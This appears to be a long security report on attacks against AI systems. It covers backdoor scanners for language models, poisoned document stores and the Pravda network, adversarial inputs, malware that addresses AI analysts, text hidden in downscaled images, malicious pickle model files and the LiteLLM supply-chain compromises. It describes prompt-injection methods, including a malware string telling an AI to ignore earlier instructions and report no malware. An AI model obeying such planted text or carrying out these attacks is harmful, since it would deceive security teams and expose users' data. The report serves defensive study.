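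Thirteen clean models is a small sample for judging false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would flag none of the thirteen about half the time. On a site where backdoored models are rare, most of that scanner's alarms would be false.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. The scanner can't examine models that a company offers only over the internet, and it works best on backdoors with one fixed output. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, where poisoned examples are a fairly large part of the data. A model may memorise 250 poisoned documents less well when they are scattered among billions of others.

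They compared Microsoft's scanner with an older one, BAIT, which looks for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. BAIT detected 77% of the backdoored Llama-3.1-8B models, and Microsoft's scanner detected 83%. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a larger trial of such methods on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. But the triggers and outputs in that trial were also fixed sentences.

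Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers without running the model, by ranking every token in its vocabulary with a statistic calculated from the weights. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Khilar fixed the rule before creating these backdoors, which makes the result more convincing. But an attacker who knows the rule can defeat it. In eight models trained with a penalty against detection, the trigger still ranked first in some parts of the weights but no longer ranked first overall.

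### Triggers that aren't fixed strings

All of these scanners have trouble when the trigger is what a text means instead of the specific words it contains. For example, an attacker could design a backdoor that activates whenever a user discusses a merger, whatever the wording, and a scanner would have no string to recover.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a test of this kind. The researchers planted a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, then had the model write 512 short texts with no prompt. Only one was related to Harry Potter, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor. This suggests that a model may leak much less about a broad subject than about a fixed phrase, though it wasn't a full test of Microsoft's scanner, which uses a different prompt and many more settings.

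Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the harmful behaviour to the meaning that triggers it. Their methods worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers already knew what the backdoor did, which a company scanning a downloaded model wouldn't know.

Another approach is to train a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* does this with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The defender can then search incoming text for the trigger or train the model to ignore it.

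A backdoor may be easier to detect as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes on a model's activations have identified backdoored behaviour with a score above 99%, in some cases without any examples of the trigger. The score is the chance that a probe rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. The researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and a high score doesn't guarantee a low false-positive rate. Still, a probe could be used to stop an agent even if nobody had discovered the trigger.

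### Poisoned document stores

Poisoning the documents a model looks up is much easier than poisoning the model. The accounts agent retrieves the passages in the supplier files that best match its question. An attacker who can add a document only has to make it resemble the expected question and contain the false answer. The same attack can work on an agent's stored memory.

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that PoisonedRAG, an attack researchers published in 2024, succeeded over 90% of the time with only five planted documents for each question. The attacker has to choose the questions in advance, but someone who wants to redirect a supplier's payments knows that the agent will ask for the supplier's account number.

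Defenders have some advantages with a document store that they lack with training data. The store usually records who added each document and when, and five new files that all answer the same narrow question ought to look odd. Deleting them ends the attack at once, whereas a developer may have to retrain a model to remove a backdoor. But a scan for hidden instructions would probably miss these files, as it would other falsified data.

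Chatbots that search the web use it as a document store, and anyone can add pages to the web. In tests of four such chatbots in April 2025, 5% of answers repeated false claims spread by a network of Russian propaganda sites. That is far lower than PoisonedRAG's success rate, partly because the chatbots could also retrieve pages from the rest of the web.

### The Pravda network

Researchers planted the backdoors in the studies above. Outside the laboratory, the best-known suspected attempt to poison AI models is the Pravda network's spread of false claims. The network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

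The network's small human audience suggests that it may be trying to influence chatbots deliberately. The Decoder reports that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which is very few for so much material if it is meant for people. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots. The researchers who named this practice "LLM grooming" wrote only of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

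NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, was less cautious and described a deliberate strategy in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). It tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time.

In the main academic reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, asking each question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim, which is the 5% mentioned above. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, but only four of those used them to support a false claim.

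Alyukov and colleagues argue that the cause was mostly data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. The links appeared in answers to narrow questions, 14 from NewsGuard's questions and 20 from questions the researchers had written to match obscure Pravda stories. Questions about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some answers that had identified a claim as disinformation.

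The difference between 33% and 5% probably has several causes. The two teams used different questions, chatbots and rules for counting. The second test also took place about seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, so AI companies had time to block the sites.

Deliberate seeding can also exploit data voids, because a flood of articles has the most influence on subjects nobody else has written about. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to do this would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda translates almost everything. But translating everything takes little effort and would fill the obscure gaps too. Lawfare attributes some chatbot errors to false stories that spread widely and others to direct attempts to corrupt the systems.

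Neither test shows that Pravda has changed any model's weights. A link in an answer suggests that the chatbot found the page in a web search, and NewsGuard itself describes an attack on the data that chatbots retrieve. To detect an effect on training, researchers would have to turn off web search and compare models trained with and without the network's articles, which only the developers can easily do. The evidence so far indicates that the network can influence answers on obscure subjects, but the purpose attributed to it is plausible rather than proven.

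Developers can block the Pravda network's domains from both training and search, as they would block a malware server, but this won't remove copies of its claims on other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles and notes on X cite the network's sites as sources. A model could therefore learn a Pravda claim from a Wikipedia page that no developer would want to block.

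### Tracing poison to whoever planted it

If a fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text, the company may notice the wrong payment within days and still have the email. Poisoned training data can take years to have an effect. A crawler first has to copy the poisoned page. A developer then has to include the page in a dataset, train a model on it and release the model, and someone has to use the trigger.

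Much of the evidence will have disappeared by then. Khodayari and colleagues found that planted text on web pages can vanish within months. A website may delete an old comment along with the account that posted it, and records of the account's IP address may not last much longer. If the planted text is a false claim, hundreds of sites may have copied the same story, and nothing in the model shows which copy it learned from.

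The delay can also hide the attacker's motive. An attacker who poisons a web page can't choose which developers will collect it, so the first victim may be unrelated to the intended one. With a trigger like the "anthropic" file path, the attacker doesn't have to be active when the harm occurs.

But a backdoor that contacts a website gives investigators a conventional lead. In the attack by Hu and colleagues, the attacker can change the script but not the address that the model has learned. A real attacker would have to control that address from when they planted the backdoor until they used it, and payment or registration records could identify the owner. If a scanner recovers the trigger, a developer who kept the training data can search it for the poisoned documents and see when the crawler collected them. A company that only downloaded the model would have to ask the developer to do this.

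## Do attackers use adversarial inputs outside the laboratory?

Researchers can fool many kinds of model with slight, calculated changes to the input, but there is hardly any evidence that criminals do the same. Those who have got past a model in practice mostly used cruder methods. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) reviews more than ten years of research on adversarial inputs, beginning with attacks on models much simpler than today's. An adversarial input works or fails as soon as a model reads it, so an attacker who uses one avoids the long wait involved in poisoning training data.

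### How tiny changes add up

Suppose a company's model gives each scanned invoice a fraud score, and the company rejects any invoice that scores above zero. The model receives the scan as a list of numbers, *x*, each giving the brightness of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. These numbers are the model's features. The attacker adds a small change, δ, chosen to

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature *i*.

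Here *f* is the model, *y* is the correct answer, and *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. ε is the most any one feature may change. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) gives a more general version, *g*(δ) ≤ ε, where *g* can be any measure of the size of the change.

The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Changing the features by δ changes the score by

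*w*₁δ₁ + *w*₂δ₂ + … + *w*ₙδₙ.

To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker reduces every feature that has a positive weight by ε and raises every feature that has a negative weight by ε. Each term then pushes the score down. With 1,000 features, weights of magnitude 0.05 and an ε of 0.02, the total shift is

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1.0.

An invoice that scored 0.6 would now score −0.4, and the company would accept it. Each pixel would contribute only 0.001 to the shift, and its brightness would change by about five steps on the usual scale of 256, which few people would notice.

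Random noise of the same size would change the score very little, because about half the pixels would push it up and half would push it down. The typical net change would be about 0.03, or 0.001 times the square root of 1,000. The attacker's changes have about thirty times the effect because they all push the score in the same direction. Adding features with the same weight would increase the attacker's effect, although models with more features often have smaller weights.

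A neural network behaves almost linearly when the changes to its input are small enough, so the attacker uses the gradient in place of a linear model's weights. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each feature increases. Foundjem and colleagues list several attacks that use it. The fast gradient sign method moves every feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and an iterative version repeats this in steps. They also list an attack that changes a single pixel, so an attacker doesn't always need thousands of small changes.

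Malware is harder to alter than a picture, because the program still has to run. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* notes that a gradient attack on features such as a file's size or contents is useful only if the attacker can build a working file with the altered features. But the change doesn't have to be small, because nobody looks at a program's bytes. The attacker can add a lot of unused text to the end of the file.

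### What the attacker knows

Researchers call an attacker "white-box" if he knows the model's internals, and "black-box" if he can only send it queries and observe the answers. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) quotes other papers to show that researchers use these terms inconsistently. The papers differ on whether a white-box attacker knows the training data, and on whether a black-box attacker has several substitute models to practise on or none. Two attacks with the same label may therefore require very different amounts of preparation.

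An attacker with the model's weights can calculate the gradient directly, while one who sees only scores can estimate it by changing one feature at a time. This would take 1,001 queries for the invoice model, but better methods need fewer. *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (labsix, 2017) describes one such method for services such as Google Cloud Vision that return scores for only a few likely labels.

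Attackers can use even fewer queries by calculating gradients on a substitute model. In *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, Lord et al. used one image classifier to attack another and succeeded 99.9% of the time, with a median of six queries. They counted any wrong answer as a success, but a fraudster usually needs a particular one.

Such results may not carry over to commercial services. In *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, Wu et al. (2025) attacked cloud services directly and had less success than published claims of over 95% within 1,000 queries. They attribute the difference to several common mistakes in earlier research.

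An attacker also has to get the altered input to the model. He can edit a digital file or alter a physical object, but a physical change has to survive the camera's angle, the lighting and the printing. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) cites experiments in which researchers misled face recognition with specially designed glasses frames, caused errors in reading road signs with stickers, and fooled models that use LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. The paper concludes that much cruder attacks are more likely and just as hard to prevent.

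MITRE's ATLAS catalogue includes two exercises, both reproduced on the website PromptRiskDB, in which teams used adversarial inputs against working services. In *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, a MITRE team evaded a commercial face-identification service after using ordinary hacking methods such as finding valid accounts. In *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a team that had obtained the target model and its data prepared adversarial inputs offline, then tested and replayed them on the live service. Because the team prepared the inputs offline, the service's defenders would have had few practice queries to notice. Both teams were testing security, so neither case shows what criminals do.

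### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019 two researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber announced that they could get malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used machine learning. They had analysed how the product extracted features from files and found that it relied heavily on strings, which are runs of readable text, and was strongly biased in favour of a particular video game.

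The researchers appended selected strings to malicious files, which changed the product's scores for those files enough to avoid detection. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that this worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The programs could still run because they didn't use the added text.

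BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, denied that the bypass was universal. It said the method defeated one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances, so other components might still have caught some of the files. According to a vulnerability notice by Jonathan Spring, Cylance patched the flaw on 21 July, three days after the announcement.

The case shows that a commercial detector was vulnerable to an attack that took little effort and no access to gradients, but not that criminals used it. The quick patch fixed only a specific weakness in one product, and other models may give too much weight to other harmless-looking features.

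### Fraud against face recognition

The best-known criminal case in ATLAS concerns a Chinese tax system. Two people bought high-definition photographs and personal information on the black market. They used an app to turn the photographs into video, then used a virtual camera, a program that replaces the phone camera's live feed with stored video. According to PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, the tax system accepted the video as a live person. Their shell company could then issue fake tax invoices to clients.

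MITRE (2023) cites this case as a real attack on AI, with "losses of over $77 million". But South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that the fake invoices totaled 500 million yuan, or about $76 million. Clients typically buy such invoices to reduce their taxes, so the lost tax was probably a fraction of that amount.

The fraud also doesn't fit the formal definition of an adversarial input very well. The model matched the face correctly but wrongly accepted a video as a live person. Defenders could look for signs of virtual-camera software on the phone without analysing the picture.

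More recent cases follow the same pattern. OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) describes a man in Nanjing who bought 1.95 million people's personal data, used face-swapping software to enter 23 accounts on a financial platform, and stole 15,996 yuan. OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025) describes local government workers in Wenzhou who wore printed masks of their colleagues' faces to clock in for them. The OECD's summaries of such incidents are machine-written, so some details may be wrong.

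In December 2025 ATLAS added a test by the identity-checking company iProov. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that iProov's team combined face-swapping tools with a virtual camera to pass checks meant to detect a live person. The team did this in a test environment, but the method closely resembles the one used in the earlier tax fraud.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

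Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence of calculated attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found none. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the company's detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, so experts had to review them by hand.

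Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data, and they examined a small set of the others more closely. Yuan, Hao and colleagues later studied 100 pages from the same data in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024). Of these, 23 had a blurry logo, 20 had cropped images and 13 had no logo. Phishers have used such tricks for decades, and none of them requires computing a model's gradients.

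Yuan and colleagues call the 9,000 pages false negatives, meaning attacks that the detector missed. Apruzzese and colleagues describe them as uncertain cases, which an expert can still stop. A sample of uncertain cases is also limited, because it would not include a page if an attacker had calculated a change so effective that the detector confidently accepted it.

A phishing page has to fool a person as well as a detector. Yuan and colleagues showed ordinary phishing pages to 235 people and altered ones to another 235. Most of the researchers' own alterations, such as a new background image, left the pages about as convincing as before, but people noticed added typing errors. The real pages that had got past the commercial detector were easier for people to spot than ordinary phishing pages. Attackers who blur a logo to evade a detector may therefore fool fewer people. Participants knew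 that the test was about phishing, so people would probably be worse at spotting these pages in everyday browsing.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose methods that take little effort, and that researchers measure this effort badly. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used only 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-place team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of adversarial algorithms. A criminal whose website may be online for only a few days could benefit more from saving time than from saving 288 queries.

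Attackers also have to beat more than one model. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the early ones block high-volume attacks before most messages reach the deep-learning model at the end. The detector's response isn't immediate, so a spammer may not know which message triggered it. But of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 78 considered only deep learning.

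"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" acknowledges that it can't prove that attackers never use gradients, and it calls for forensic methods that could identify inputs made with them. Without such methods, an investigator may be unable to tell whether an attacker calculated a change to an input or guessed it.

### Has the answer changed since 2022?

Newer studies mostly agree with Apruzzese and colleagues, but few add independent evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) studies models that detect intruders in network traffic. Outsiders can't normally query these models or see their gradients, and changing one feature of the traffic often forces changes in others. The paper concludes that simple, blind changes are the most practical attack. However, it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that real attackers don't use gradient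 attacks.

The largest study of phishing pages is *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested seven detectors that compare a page's appearance with that of well-known brands. The table gives results for 4,190 phishing pages, one from each group of similar pages, and for 2,500 copies of legitimate pages.

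| Detector | Phishing pages caught | Legitimate pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PhishZoo | 76.1% | 93.9% |
| Involution | 60.6% | 4.0% |
| Phishpedia | 57.2% | 16.2% |
| PhishIntention | 49.1% | 0% |
| VisualPhishNet | 33.8% | 13.5% |
| EMD | 27.5% | 26.4% |
| DynaPhish | 22.0% | 0% |

PhishZoo caught the most phishing pages only because it flagged almost every page. The two false-positive rates of zero are less impressive than they look because the legitimate pages were monthly copies of only 100 websites.

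Ji and colleagues examined 6,000 of the failures by hand. Some phishers had removed the logo or changed its colour, and one had written "FACEBOOK" in capitals. Others had removed the login form that a detector looks for. The researchers' own calculated changes to logos also fooled several detectors, so the laboratory attacks do work. But the phishing pages date from July 2021 to July 2023, so the study doesn't cover what attackers did later.

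*TraceScope* (2026) reports a more recent comparison, in which detectors that depend on logos caught between about 0% and 12% of phishing pages without one, while the TraceScope system caught 56%. One such page showed Korean speakers a warning that their account was restricted and asked for their email address and password. The system flagged it partly because the page loaded disguised code from a suspicious address. Other attackers put their forms on Google Forms, whose domain has a good reputation.

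Attackers can also stop a detector from seeing the phishing page. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that recipients at five companies reported over ten months, after the messages had passed every security layer. To analyse them, the researchers had to build a tool that overcomes cloaking, which shows scanners a harmless page and victims the real one. A phisher could also delay the logo until a detector has taken its screenshot.

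*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients to choose which parts of a file to change. The paper acknowledges that a real attacker might instead try random changes and keep the best, which would leave defenders with a similar problem.

Attacks may also be getting cheaper. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thought that the expensive part of an attack was building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature. Coding models can now do much of that work. The old conclusion that attackers use simple methods still fits the published cases, but it is weak grounds for assuming that they will continue to do so.

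### Malware that contains messages for AI analysts

Security teams now give suspicious programs to language models and ask what the code does. A malware author can add text to the program that a computer never executes but a model may read. This resembles the Cylance bypass, except that the text contains an instruction instead of misleading evidence.

In June 2025 the security company Check Point described a malicious program containing text that told any AI reading the code to ignore its earlier instructions and reply that it had found no malware. Check Point tried the program on two OpenAI models, and neither followed the instructions. The program seemed unfinished, so it may have been an experiment. In December 2025 the security company Koi reported a malicious software package containing a line addressed to AI tools that described its code as legitimate.

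These cases show that attackers have tried the idea, but they don't show that it has fooled a security product. The message may even make the malware easier to catch. Ordinary programs have little reason to ask an AI to declare them safe, so an analyst could write a simple text rule to detect such requests. Like other rules that match phrases, it would miss reworded requests and flag harmless quotations.

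The safer design lets the model's verdict add to the evidence against a file but never cancel it. If a sandbox detects a program stealing passwords, a reassuring sentence in the program's code should not change the result.

### Instructions hidden in images

A multimodal model accepts images as well as text and can read words in a picture. An attacker could therefore hide instructions in a scanned invoice attached to an email, and a detector that searches only the email's text would miss them.

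In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated a way to hide instructions in an image so that the model sees them but the user doesn't. Many applications shrink large images before passing them to a model. The shrinking program calculates each new pixel from a group of old ones, so an attacker who knows the method can choose the original pixels to make text appear only in the smaller image. The researchers used this against several Google products, and in one case got an agent to send them a user's calendar data.

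This was a demonstration, and the agent had permission to use a connected tool without asking the user. Defenders can run text recognition on the exact shrunken image that the model receives, since checking the original would miss the words. They can also show the user that image, or reject oversized images instead of shrinking them.

### What defenders can monitor

An attacker who refines an input by trial and error has to send many versions of it. Blacklight, a detector that Huiying Li and colleagues presented in 2022, hashes overlapping pieces of each image and flags images that have many hashes in common. It detected all eight query-based attacks they tried, often after a handful of queries.

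Attackers who know about such a detector can adapt. In 2023 Ryan Feng and colleagues first sent queries to learn how similar two images could be before the detector reacted, then made later queries just different enough to avoid detection. Their method raised attackers' success against several detectors, including Blacklight, from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. Blacklight's original result is therefore a poor guide to its performance against a careful attacker.

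Attackers can get around a limit on each account's queries by using many accounts, for example 100 accounts that send ten queries each. The service can stop this by comparing queries from all accounts, if it keeps enough history. Attackers can also spread their queries over time. At one query a day, an attack that needs 1,000 queries would take nearly three years, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. An attack that needs only six queries, as in the experiment by Lord et al., would take less than a week.

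Similar queries are often innocent. An honest supplier sends almost the same invoice every month, and a customer may retake a blurred photo of a document five times. An analyst could give more weight to a series of queries when the differences between them have no obvious purpose and the model's score moves steadily in one direction.

Defenders can also watch for inputs unlike the training data. This would have flagged most of the 9,000 phishing pages that confused the commercial detector. But Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of that detector's failures to natural changes that its developers couldn't have predicted, such as new page designs. An alarm often means that the model needs new training examples. This monitoring may also miss an input with a very small δ, which is designed to look almost the same as an ordinary one.

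Disagreement between models is a third possible warning, because a change calculated against one model may not fool another. Ji and colleagues found that their altered logos often did fool other models, so comparing two models that both rely on logos is a weak check. As with text filters, a second model that checks different evidence should help more. PhishIntention, for example, works much like Phishpedia but also checks whether the page asks for login details. It wrongly flagged none of the legitimate pages but caught fewer of the phishing pages than Phishpedia did. A company that sent the disagreements to an analyst could catch some of the pages PhishIntention missed, but the analyst would also have to review Phishpedia's false alarms.

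## How are attacks through model files, packages and agent add-ons tracked?

An attacker can compromise an AI system through a malicious component without fooling its model. The accounts agent's builders might download a model from Hugging Face, install dozens of software packages and connect an add-on for sending email. Any of these can contain code that steals passwords. Such code creates files and network connections, so the indicators malware analysts already use work much better here than for planted text or poisoned data.

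### How a model file can run code

A model file mostly contains the model's weights, which many developers save with Python's built-in pickle module. A pickle file is a series of small instructions that the loading program follows in order to rebuild the saved data. One kind of instruction calls a Python function named in the file. Legitimate files use it to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can name a function that starts another program. The attacker's code then runs as soon as someone loads the model, before anyone gives it any input.

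The safetensors format prevents this attack because its files contain only arrays of numbers and a short description of them, with no instructions for the loading program to carry out. But the numbers may still contain a backdoor. A model's repository may also include separate Python files that users have to run, and the format doesn't make those safe. Converting a suspicious pickle file to safetensors is also risky, because the conversion program normally has to load the pickle first.

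### Two malicious models on Hugging Face

In 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that contained a reverse shell, a program that connects to an attacker's computer and takes commands from it. The attacker had put this code at the start of the pickle data, and the data shortly after it was corrupt. Anyone who loaded the file would see an error, but the code would already have run.

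Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, had flagged neither model. One likely reason is that the attacker had compressed the files in an unusual format. The format also stopped the standard loading function from opening them, and ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a test of a new method.

ReversingLabs tested whether corruption alone could hide malicious code. It built a harmless pickle file that created a text file when loaded, then broke it by inserting one byte near the end. Picklescan warned about the intact version. It reported an error for the broken one but missed the dangerous function, even though loading the file still created the text file. Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours of hearing about them and changed Picklescan to handle broken files.

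Picklescan checks files against a list of dangerous functions, and researchers at the security company Checkmarx found functions that could run code but weren't on the list. ReversingLabs's own product flagged the two models because their code could run commands, start processes and open network connections. This approach is harder to evade, but ReversingLabs acknowledges that such code isn't always malicious, and it gives no false-positive rate. These findings show that an attacker can get past a scanner, but they don't measure how often scanners fail.

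ReversingLabs published four file hashes, two repository names and one internet address. A company can search its disks for the hashes, its download records for the names and its network logs for the address. The hashes and the address are near the bottom of Bianco's pyramid, and the attacker can evade a search for the names by opening a new account.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use models from many developers through one interface. A machine that runs it often holds the keys to several paid AI services and sometimes to databases and cloud accounts.

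The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, an open-source security scanner. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, explain that an attacker abused an automated process on GitHub that ran code proposed by outsiders and gave it access to Trivy's secrets. Trivy's developers disclosed a theft on 1 March and replaced their credentials, but Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* reports that they missed some. On 19 March a group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to release a malicious version of Trivy. The malware stole secrets before the scan ran, so users saw nothing unusual.

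LiteLLM's release system ran Trivy too. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) describe three mistakes their company, LiteLLM, made. The system didn't pin Trivy to a specific version, it ran every step in one shared environment, and it kept long-lived publishing credentials there. The malicious Trivy scanner could therefore read the token for PyPI, the public site from which developers install Python packages. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two versions of LiteLLM to PyPI without changing the project's code on GitHub.

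The first, 1.82.7, ran its malicious code only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. The second, 1.82.8, also contained a file called litellm_init.pth. Python runs files of this type whenever it starts, so any Python program on the machine would set off the malware, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. Both versions collected passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets and sent them to the attackers.

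FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how a bug exposed malware in the LiteLLM package. Each copy of the malware started a new Python process, which set off another copy, until one of FutureSearch's machines crashed. An engineer used the coding agent Claude Code to help trace the crash to LiteLLM, which an add-on running in a code editor had installed automatically. After FutureSearch raised the alarm, hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion on GitHub with junk comments. The researcher Rami McCarthy found that 76% of these accounts overlapped with a network that had disrupted earlier warnings about Trivy.

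Ordinary indicators were useful here. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) listed the .pth file and two domains that received stolen data, one imitating LiteLLM's own domain and the other Checkmarx's. OSV (2026), a public database of software flaws, recorded the malicious versions and the fake LiteLLM domain in a format that scanners can read. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that the attackers had used the fake Checkmarx domain the day before, in an attack on one of Checkmarx's tools. A company that had blocked that domain before the LiteLLM attack would have stopped version 1.82.7 from sending out stolen data, but not version 1.82.8, which used the fake LiteLLM domain.

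### How many people installed the malicious versions?

The published figures disagree.

| Source | Time online | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |
| Snyk | About 3 hours | Not given |

The longer time is probably right. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) comes from the people who quarantined the package, and it counts more than twice as many downloads as FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, which covers only the first 46 minutes. The two counts are fairly consistent if FutureSearch stopped counting too early, since they work out to about 780 downloads a minute for PyPI and 1,020 for FutureSearch. Press reports of 47,000 downloads in three hours combine FutureSearch's count with the longer period.

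Neither figure measures the number of victims. An automated system may download the same package many times a day, and a developer who had version 1.82.7 but never loaded the proxy server was unaffected. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. The archive is better evidence of harm, although a company's domain could appear in it because a supplier or customer installed the package.

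PyPI and LiteLLM removed both versions the same day. LiteLLM then replaced its credentials, paused releases and hired Google's Mandiant to investigate. It compared earlier releases with the source code on GitHub and published the hashes of those that matched, so users could confirm that their copies were clean. Version 1.83.0, built on a new release system, was available by 30 March.

Datadog Security Labs advises users who uninstall the package to also treat every credential on the affected machine as stolen and search for other software the malware may have left there. FutureSearch adds that developers should delete stored copies of the package, because an installer may otherwise reuse them.

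### Was hackerbot-claw responsible?

Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) attributes the LiteLLM attack to hackerbot-claw, an autonomous program that supposedly stole the publishing token and uploaded the malicious versions without human direction. The article also claims that anyone who updated LiteLLM received the bot.

The evidence doesn't support that account. The incident reports by PyPI and LiteLLM don't mention hackerbot-claw, and FutureSearch's analysis of the malware describes a password stealer, not an autonomous bot. Datadog and BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* both attribute the attack to TeamPCP. The BoostSecurity report describes two messages that the researcher Adnan Khan saw on the group's Telegram channel that morning. One announced another large supply-chain attack, and the other hinted at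 a project with more than 35,000 GitHub stars (a measure of popularity). McCarthy worked out that the project was LiteLLM.

Hackerbot-claw may have been involved earlier. Help Net Security reports that it attacked badly configured GitHub projects in February, around the time someone first broke into Trivy. If it stole from Trivy, it may have made TeamPCP's attack possible, but that would not mean it attacked LiteLLM on its own. According to Trend Micro, the campaign wasn't aimed specifically at AI, and LiteLLM was one of several projects affected.

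### The second LiteLLM compromise

On 21 October 2026 attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, although the company had strengthened its release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the new protections, which included signatures, short-lived publishing tokens and a publishing account tied to one laptop in the office. But that week the team had temporarily let more people publish releases so that two engineers could send out fixes every day.

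*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that had been in a public repository since May. The attackers used the key to find three engineers' GitHub tokens, apparently in the logs of an internal LiteLLM installation. Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in the text it exchanges with a model, so an installation that logs this text also logs the token.

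The attackers used one engineer's account to change the release process, a second to approve the release and a third to delete records of their actions. The release process then built LiteLLM from a repository owned by "Berri-AI" instead of the real "BerriAI", and signed the result. Some of these details may change, because LiteLLM has since warned that parts of its first description of the attack, on which the press reports relied, were wrong or incomplete.

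### Add-ons that turn malicious

Agents often connect to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Help Net Security describes a package called postmark-mcp as the first malicious MCP server that researchers found in the wild. Its publisher released fifteen clean versions before adding one line of code that sent users' data elsewhere.

Anyone who had inspected an early version would have been right to approve it. To catch the change, a reviewer would have had to compare each new version with the previous one, because a single added line is easy to miss when reading the whole program.

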